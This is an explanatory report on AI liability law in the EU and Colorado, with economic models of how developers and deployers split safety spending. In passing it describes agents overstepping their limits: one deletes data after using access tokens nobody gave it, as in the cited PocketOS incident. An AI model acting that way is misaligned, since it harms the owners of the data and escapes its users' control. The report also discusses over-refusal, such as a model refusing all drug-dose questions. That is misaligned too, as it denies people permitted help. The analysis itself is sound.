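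Deployers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and no other data will work. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This change could improve testing, but the law doesn't require deployers to run such tests, so a company that would rather not know the results can skip them.

### Strict liability for software makers

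The AI Act lets regulators fine companies but does not compensate the people those companies harm. Compensation comes from other laws, including the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defects.

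Suppose a French hospital uses AI software to write up visits, and the software drops a patient's penicillin allergy from a note. Another doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient ends up in intensive care. A claim against the software's vendor would go roughly like this:

1. The patient must prove the injury, a defect in the software and a causal link between them, but not that the vendor was careless. The software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. As Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, note, the court considers reasonably foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release.
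2. If the patient's evidence makes the claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results.
3. The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose that evidence, if the software broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that they are likely. The vendor may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

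If the underlying language model was the defective component, its developer is also liable. The patient can then claim the full amount from either company, and no liability cap in their contracts can reduce that amount.

Delaying the AI Act weakens this protection. A hospital patient could obtain a presumption of defect by showing a breach of the Act's safety requirements, but those requirements do not yet apply. The vendor may also argue that the false note was information, which the directive does not count as a product. The directive clearly excludes the text of an e-book but covers the software that displays it. It is less clear whether the directive covers a sentence generated by software, and courts will have to decide.

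The directive does not cover many of the people AI failures harm. The hospital is not liable under the directive if it used the software as supplied. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it presented the software as its own or substantially modified it, for instance by retraining it, before putting it into use. Otherwise the patient has to prove that the hospital was negligent.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not cover Moffatt's overpaid fare, Mobley's rejections or the rental firms' lost bookings, even if they had happened in Europe.

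Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. If a country misses the deadline, the patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a private vendor, although the country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### What negligence law has to cover

In September 2022, the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on fault, including those against deployers. Courts could have ordered a deployer to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a claimant showed that the deployer had ignored the instructions or supplied irrelevant data, the court could have presumed that this fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

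A patient suing the hospital therefore depends on national law, which differs among the 27 member states. In general, the patient must show what a careful hospital would have done and that doing it would have prevented the injury, but the hospital holds most of the evidence. Once Article 26 applies, breaching it should help show carelessness but will not automatically prove causation.

Lawyers disagree about how well negligence suits AI. Reed and colleagues expect rules based on foreseeing and controlling risks to become increasingly unworkable as systems become more autonomous. Blycha and colleagues answer that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not exactly how it happens, and that published incidents have put deployers on notice. They rely largely on Australian and English cases and are promoting their own technical system for controlling agents, but their point about foreseeability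 is persuasive. After the PocketOS incident, a company that gives an agent broad access can hardly claim that nobody could foresee a deletion. Causation is harder to prove, because the injured person must connect a specific missing precaution to a specific output.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A deployer that followed the law's detailed procedures would have been presumed to have taken such care. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the 2024 law as a broad governance framework.

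Companies immediately objected to the law's scope, its potential burden on businesses adopting AI, and uncertainty about how to comply (Byte Back, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the law but had reservations, partly because it regulated discriminatory results regardless of intent. Disparate impact law had already done this for decades. The Trump administration argued that the law might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

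Supporters included the advocacy group Consumer Reports, which wanted legislators to strengthen the law before it took effect. The best argument for a duty of care is that a law that relies on complaints, as New York City's does in practice, will miss most discrimination. The best argument against it is that a small employer cannot tell how much testing counts as reasonable, particularly for a product it cannot inspect. The 2024 law partly met this objection by exempting some employers with fewer than 50 staff from the most demanding procedures.

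Colorado legislators failed to agree on amendments to the state's AI law in spring 2025, and that August they postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026. In March 2026, the Colorado AI Policy Working Group released a draft replacement, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026). A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the original law on 27 April, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, and the original law never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

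Federal pressure and the approaching deadline explain Colorado's review better than the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its own rules, which Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists among the concerns that prompted the review. Colorado's working group had a draft two months before that agreement.

The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

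| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Required of developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk-management programme and regular impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Removed |
| After an adverse decision | Main reasons for the decision | Description of the decision and the technology's role |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
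| Vendor's documents | Uses, data, limits, testing and steps against discrimination | Uses, categories of data, limits and instructions |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

The new law applies to decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, though it largely exempts insurers and healthcare organisations that other rules cover. It covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. An employer that gives the software's grade the same weight as the CV is therefore still covered.

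Vendors must notify deployers within a reasonable time about updates likely to change the results materially, but an employer may still learn of an update only after the software has graded hundreds of applicants. Vendors and deployers must keep records for three years.

Colorado's legislature assumed that enforcement would need the equivalent of 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 800 hours a year, and provided $46,190. If an investigation takes 40 hours, the state can investigate about 20 companies a year. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. A company that neglects its notices can therefore probably wait until it is caught before fixing them.

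A pending challenge by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, could delay the start of even this law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### A rejected applicant under both systems

Suppose a woman applies for a job at the German retailer that pays €3,000 a month. The software gives her a low grade because of a two-year gap in her CV, when she was being treated for cancer. No recruiter reads the application. Another woman with the same history applies to a company in Denver that uses the same software.

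| | Germany, December 2026 | Germany, once the postponed duties apply | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can she learn that AI was used? | Perhaps, under data protection law | Yes, and she can ask for an explanation | Yes, before the decision and again within 30 days after it |
| Can she prove discrimination? | Difficult, but suspicious facts can shift the burden of proof | Somewhat easier with an explanation and logs | Difficult before suing; a lawsuit gives access to more evidence |
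| Who might have to pay? | Mainly the employer | Mainly the employer | The employer and the vendor, according to fault |

In December 2026, a job applicant in Germany has her best chance of learning about an automated grade on her application through data protection law, which gives people information about significant decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it draws strongly on it. A grade probably qualifies if it determines whether anyone reads the application, but probably not if recruiters read every application carefully. The AI Act's right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so it probably has no effect yet.

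The applicant in Denver should see a notice that the employer uses such software, though a prominent link to it near the application form is enough. After the rejection, she can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The new law gives her no right to see her grade or to learn that the gap lowered it. If she asks for a human review, a trained reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the grade and could discover the mistake, but the company may have filled the job by then.

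In Germany, the applicant must first establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the employer must then show that it did not discriminate. The EU's highest court has held that a rejected applicant has no general right to information about the successful candidate, but that an employer's refusal to give any information may count against it. Colorado's new law does not shift the burden of proof to the employer. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other, but the most useful ones may stay secret, as when Workday succeeded in keeping its bias tests privileged.

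Colorado does more to make the vendor pay. Its law allows a vendor to be held liable under state discrimination law if the employer used the software as intended, which avoids much of the dispute over legal agents in the Workday case. Courts must divide fault between the vendor and the employer. If the damages are $60,000 and a court attributes 70% of the fault to the vendor, the vendor's share is $42,000 and the employer's is $18,000. An indemnity that shifts either company's share to the other is void. This is close to Reed and colleagues' recommendation to allocate responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge and control.

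The rule has an exception useful to developers of general models. A developer is not liable for a use that it did not intend, document or market, and its indemnity for such a use remains valid if the developer has supplied the required documents. So an employer in Denver that ranks CVs with a general chatbot, against the developer's usage policy, might have to pay all the damages and the developer's legal costs.

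The German applicant's claim is mainly against the retailer. If she would not have got the job even in a fair process, German law caps her compensation at three months' pay, which is €9,000 in her case. Hiring an expert to analyse the grading software could easily cost more.

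## Two economic models of safety spending by developers and deployers

The European Union and Colorado both impose duties on companies that build AI systems and on companies that use them. A duty on one company can also change how much the other spends on safety. Two recent economic models of this effect differ on whether a mild rule that covers only deployers can leave the product less safe than no rule would.

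### The cheapest cost avoider

Economists who study accident law often start from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that the party that could prevent an accident most cheaply should pay for the damage. Suppose a chatbot keeps misstating a travel company's refund rule. The travel company could correct the chatbot's instructions for $100, while the developer would have to spend $50,000 to retrain the model. If the travel company has to pay for the wrong answers, it will spend the $100. If the developer has to pay for them, it may waste $50,000 or stop serving travel companies.

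It is often unclear which party can prevent a harm most cheaply. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue thinks that for bad financial advice and failed transactions it may well be the AI developer or the adviser. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a registered securities firm using a generic model is far more likely than the developer to be better placed to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because it has a compliance team. Both could be right, because bad advice and failed transactions need different precautions from breaches of securities law.

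The principle works best when one party's precaution is enough. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) calls this alternative care and gives the example of a dangerous product, which the producer can make safer or the user can handle cautiously. Under joint care, each party's precautions make the other's more useful. For instance, a developer's warning that its model searches for access tokens helps only if the deployer removes the tokens.

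Even when a precaution by either party would be enough, both may fail to take one. Suppose a faulty booking agent will cause $10,000 of losses a year, which the developer could prevent for $6,000 and the deployer for $7,000. Neither knows the other's cost, so each thinks a court is equally likely to blame either of them. Each expects to pay $5,000 on average, which is less than prevention would cost, so neither acts.

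Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the tragedy of common safety and show that fines can solve it. A company owes a fine for breaking a rule of conduct whether or not an accident follows, so it gains nothing by relying on the other company's precautions. They assume an ideal regulator, setting aside problems such as an industry gaining control of the agency that oversees it.

Making one party pay for everything has a more general weakness, which Diamond and Mirrlees (1975) point out in *On the Assignment of Liability*. When the size of the harm depends on several parties' decisions, shifting the cost from one to another will not usually lead all of them to decide efficiently. Making the cheapest avoider pay is then the better of two imperfect arrangements.

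*Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) considers accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. It splits Calabresi's principle into six factors, including who can most cheaply cut back the risky activity and who can best bear the risk. These factors can point to different parties. For example, a hospital can most easily limit its use of a note-writing tool, while the vendor can spread the cost of errors over thousands of customers. Sharing the loss between them may then work better than making either one bear all of it.

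### How a rule for deployers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a "domain specialist" that adapts it for a particular use. The specialist could be an integrator or a deployer that does its own adapting, and is called the deployer here. The simplest version of their game has one attribute, safety, measured as a single number. The developer first raises safety from zero to some level, and the deployer then adds more. Customers pay for the final level, and the two companies split the revenue:

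- The developer's payoff is its share of r × (final safety), minus c₀ × (the developer's contribution)².
- The deployer's payoff is its share of r × (final safety), minus c₁ × (the deployer's contribution)².

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the contributions are squared, each further improvement costs more than the last.

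Suppose r is 2, each company gets half the revenue, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each company then earns 1 for every unit of final safety. The deployer moves last, so we work out its decision first. It adds safety until the next small improvement would cost as much as it brings in, which happens at 0.5 regardless of how much the developer contributed. The developer does the same calculation and also contributes 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, so each company earns 1.0, spends 0.25 on safety, and has a payoff of 0.75.

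Now suppose a regulator requires the deployer's finished product to reach a safety of 0.8, which is below the 1.0 it reaches without a rule. The developer can now contribute nothing and still count on a safety of 0.8, because the deployer has to make up the difference. The developer's payoff rises to 0.80. The deployer's falls to 0.80 − 0.64 = 0.16, which is still better than leaving the market. Compared with no rule, the deployer contributes 0.3 more and the developer 0.5 less, so the product is less safe.

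The table shows what other rules would do in the same example.

| Minimum safety required | Developer contributes | Deployer contributes | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Deployer 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Deployer 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
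| Developer 0.6, deployer 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone makes the product safer, but the developer then does just enough to keep the deployer in business and takes all the profit. With rules on both companies, the developer cannot withdraw, the product is just as safe, and both companies earn more than they would without regulation.

Without a regulator, an agreement to contribute 0.6 would break down even though both companies gain from it, because the developer has to go first. Once the developer has contributed 0.6, the deployer does better by adding 0.5 than by keeping its promise (0.85 against 0.84), which leaves the developer with 0.74, less than it started with. Laufer and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma and describe regulation as a commitment device, since it holds each company to a promise it would otherwise break.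 They suggest this might be why some companies ask for regulation.

The level of the requirements still matters. In this example, the companies' combined payoff is highest if the developer must reach 1 and the finished product must reach 2. Doubling both requirements would leave neither company with any profit.

Only some weak rules reduce safety. In the example, a requirement below 0.75 changes nothing, because the developer earns more by contributing as before, but a requirement between 0.75 and 1.0 reduces safety. The harmful range would start at about 0.63 if the developer took three-quarters of the revenue, and at 0.875 if it took a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful range exists for any split in which both companies get a share of the revenue, as long as costs have this squared form.

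In another version of the model, the companies invest in both safety and performance. In one example with a developer and three deployers in different fields, a safety requirement for the deployers alone makes the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a requirement for the developer prevents this. In some simulations with a rule for deployers only, the developer spends its whole budget on performance and leaves safety to the deployer.

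Laufer's article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, applies the idea to software that summarises doctors' notes. The developer decides on training, general tests and safeguards, while the software company decides on clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. If a rule covers only the software company's decisions, the developer may put less into training, tests and safeguards. Laufer adds that the economic model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best.

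In the model, companies invest in safety because customers pay for it. This assumption fits a travel company that loses bookings when its chatbot gives bad answers, but it fits hiring software less well, because the employer buys the software and the applicants bear much of the harm. If nobody paid more for safer software, the companies in this model would not invest in safety at all, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment.

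### Deployers that bear the cost of accidents

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives deployers a different reason to invest: accidents cost them money, through fines or damaged reputations. One of his examples is a group of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad advice about cancellation terms. The game has four steps:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
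2. Each deployer negotiates a fee with the developer.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety work to add.
4. The deployers compete for customers.

Tsoy measures safety work by the number of examples used in safety training. The developer's n examples are worth n^ρ of a deployer's own, where ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the developer's work transfers to the deployer's task. A deployer that adds k examples has the equivalent of k + n^ρ examples of its own, and its avoidable accident losses on each sale are b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β. Here b sets the size of the losses, and β sets how quickly training reduces them.

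A deployer adds examples until the next one costs as much as the losses it prevents. This happens at a total of k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of an example and A is how strongly the deployer's profit depends on its costs. Each deployer therefore adds max(0, k_m − n^ρ) examples, which makes the total the larger of k_m and n^ρ.

Suppose k_m is 100, ρ is 0.5, and 200 deployers use the model. An example costs the same whoever collects it.

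| Developer's examples | Worth to each deployer | Each deployer adds | Total safety work behind each product | Examples that all the companies pay for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 14,400 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |

Raising the developer's examples from 2,500 to 10,000 makes the products no safer, because the deployers stop doing their own work. The change moves the cost to the developer and saves 2,500 examples overall, since the developer's 7,500 extra examples replace 10,000 from the 200 deployers. With fewer than 150 deployers, the same change would increase the total cost. So in this model the cheapest avoider depends partly on how many customers the developer has.

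#### Why the developer may invest too little

In Tsoy's main model, the developer bears no accident losses. It invests in safety because deployers pay higher fees for a safer AI model. But it has to negotiate those fees, so it gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose the developer charges subscriptions and negotiation gives it half of what deployers gain. At 2,500 examples, one more would save each of the 200 deployers about 0.01 of an example, or two examples in all. The developer gets half of that saving, which just covers the cost of the extra example, so it stops at 2,500, although total profits would be highest at 10,000.

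The deployers would gain by jointly paying the developer to spend more on safety, but each negotiates its own fee, and most of the benefit of any extra payment would go to the others. Tsoy finds that the problem is worse when developers charge by the amount of text processed, as many do, because the developer then earns less from a safer model than it would if it sold subscriptions.

#### Why competing deployers may invest a lot

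A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. Much of its gain comes from its rivals' profits, so competing deployers invest more in safety than they would if they were maximising their combined profit.

With ten deployers, products that are moderately good substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, competition leads to a total of 100, while the industry's profit would be highest at 50. The best level for the companies and their customers together is about 97, so most of the amount above 50 benefits customers. The figure of 97 does not include uncompensated harm from accidents.

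Deployers' incentive to spend on safety depends on how much of the loss they bear. If β is 1 and deployers bear only half the losses because half of the harmed customers never complain, k_m falls from 100 to about 71. If the developer still supplies the equivalent of 50, each deployer cuts its own safety work from 50 to about 21, and avoidable accidents rise by about 41%.

#### Why weak rules do not backfire

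In Tsoy's model, a requirement below k_m has no effect. Laufer and colleagues reach a different result, which Tsoy attributes to their simpler treatment of costs and to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly.

More specifically, the formulas suggest that the results differ because unregulated deployers respond differently when the developer does less. In the first model's example, an unregulated deployer always adds 0.5, so if the developer does less, the product is less safe and the developer loses revenue. A rule removes that loss by forcing the deployer to make up the difference. In Tsoy's model, the deployer makes up the difference even without a rule, to avoid accident losses. It then has less to gain from the AI model and pays a lower fee, so the weak rule gives the developer no new reason to cut back.

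Requirements above k_m do make products safer. If every product had to reach a total of 150, the developer would stay at 2,500 examples and each of the 200 deployers would double its own work from 50 to 100, for 22,500 examples in all. Requiring the developer to do all the work would also take 22,500. The fewest examples, 20,000, are needed when the developer collects 10,000 and each deployer adds 50. So there is a case for rules on both even in a model where a rule for deployers alone does not backfire.

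### How the assumptions affect the results

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | None; one deployer in the main proofs | At least two similar deployers compete |
| Reward for safety | More revenue | Lower accident losses |
| Bargaining | Revenue shares set before anyone invests | Fees negotiated after the developer invests |
| Enforcement | Perfect | Perfect |
| Catastrophic risk | Not treated separately | Excluded |
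| Harm to outsiders | Not counted | Harm to consumers, in an appendix |

A small company that accepts a developer's published price does not bargain in either of these ways. If the fee it pays does not depend on how much safety work the developer has done, the main incentive in Tsoy's model is weak, although the developer might still lose customers if its AI model became noticeably worse. Tsoy also finds that competition between developers for the same deployers lowers fees but does not change how much the developers invest in safety, as long as switching is costly.

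In Tsoy's model, if the law moves part of the existing accident losses from deployers to the developer, safety spending and profits stay the same because the developer raises its fees to compensate. This implies that liability caps in vendor contracts affect prices but not safety. But the result requires each deployer to negotiate its own safety work with the developer as well as its fee. Standard contracts involve little such negotiation, so a cap probably does weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety in practice. In the model, adding new liability encourages safety work by making accidents more expensive, but discourages it by making AI products less profitable.

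Perfect enforcement is a strong assumption, given how rarely New York City caught employers that skipped bias audits. In the first model's example, a deployer that receives a model with no safety work earns 0.16 if it obeys the rule requiring safety of 0.8 and 0.25 if it stops at 0.5. It will break the rule unless the expected fine is more than 0.09. If the developer does no safety work because it expects the deployer to comply, but the deployer doesn't, final safety is 0.5, half the level without the rule.

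Deployers can also respond to liability by using less AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a doctor using an AI tool that works less well for disadvantaged patients. The doctor is liable if relying on the tool leads to the wrong treatment. As liability rises, the doctor at first uses the tool less for those patients, who lose whatever benefit it offered. The AI company spends more on accuracy for them only once liability passes a certain level, and the doctor then uses the tool more. Moderate liability for the deployer may therefore be worse for the patients it is meant to protect than no liability or high liability. In the model, a company required to make the tool equally accurate for both groups often does so largely by making it less accurate for the other patients.

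The biggest omission is people outside the contract. A rejected job applicant is not a customer of either company, and if the applicant never finds out about the software, neither company bears the loss. In Tsoy's terms, b is too small, and both companies invest too little however they split the cost. Tsoy's appendix adds uncompensated harm to consumers, but in the model this does not always justify more safety work, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, and some accidents happen however good the training is.

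Neither economic model should guide policy on catastrophic risks, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon. A company can owe far more than it owns after a disaster, so the threat of having to pay damages has a limited effect. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate for the most advanced AI, and in some respects perverse, because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check in advance that developers are investigating and reducing them.

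### Which gaps a developer can close

Tsoy's ρ is one way to sort the gaps in a deployer's controls. This use is an interpretation that goes beyond the model, which covers only safety training and includes no estimate of ρ for any real task.

To supply the equivalent of 100 of a deployer's own examples, a developer needs about 167 examples if ρ is 0.9, 10,000 if it is 0.5, and a hundred billion billion if it is 0.1. So the developer is clearly the cheapest avoider for some gaps, but no realistic amount of its work would be enough for others.

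A developer can do the most about behaviour that is wrong in nearly every deployment. It can train a model to stop and ask by default before using a login nobody gave it, or to refuse to cite a source it cannot find. A hospital and a bank would both benefit, so ρ is high. But the developer has to change the model itself, because a fix to its own products, like Anthropic's to Claude Code, does not reach people who use the model through other companies' products.

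Refusals can also make an AI model less useful. Tsoy's economic model leaves this out because it assumes that extra safety training never reduces usefulness. For example, a developer that trains its AI model to refuse all questions about drug doses protects the customers of a travel chatbot but makes the model worse for a hospital pharmacy.

Warnings transfer well too, since a developer can describe a known weakness once for all its customers, but they require joint care.

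Gaps in permissions, local data and staffing are at the other extreme. For these, ρ is close to zero, or does not apply because a model cannot learn the missing control. Training cannot tell a model what a particular token gives access to, or give a hospital enough nurses to answer its sepsis alerts.

Many gaps lie between these extremes, and an integrator is often the best company to close them. It knows more than the developer about the product's purpose, and its work reaches more customers than any one deployer's. It can require a person to approve deletions, log what an agent does, and retest its product when the underlying model changes. A bank using the product would still need to test whether it follows the bank's refund rules.

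Blycha and colleagues reach a similar division from a legal perspective. They would make whoever controls a layer of the system liable for failures in it, and they note that recording a company as the system's owner does not by itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control. But the company in control may lack the skill to prevent failures. For example, a small firm may be the only one in a position to restrict an agent's permissions but not know how. Reed and colleagues point out that the companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, although they customise it for the settings where harm occurs.

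Some accidents happen only when the developer and the deployer both leave a gap. For example, an agent might delete data because the model uses any access token it finds and the deployer's token allows too much. Either company could prevent the accident by closing its own gap, so each has a reason to wait for the other. Suppose 10,000 deployers each face a 1% chance of such a deletion every year, or about 100 deletions a year in total. If the developer trained the model to misuse tokens 90% less often, that would prevent about 90 of them, far more than any single deployer could. But each deployer would still face a 0.1% chance every year, and a deployer that cannot accept that risk would have to restrict its own token.
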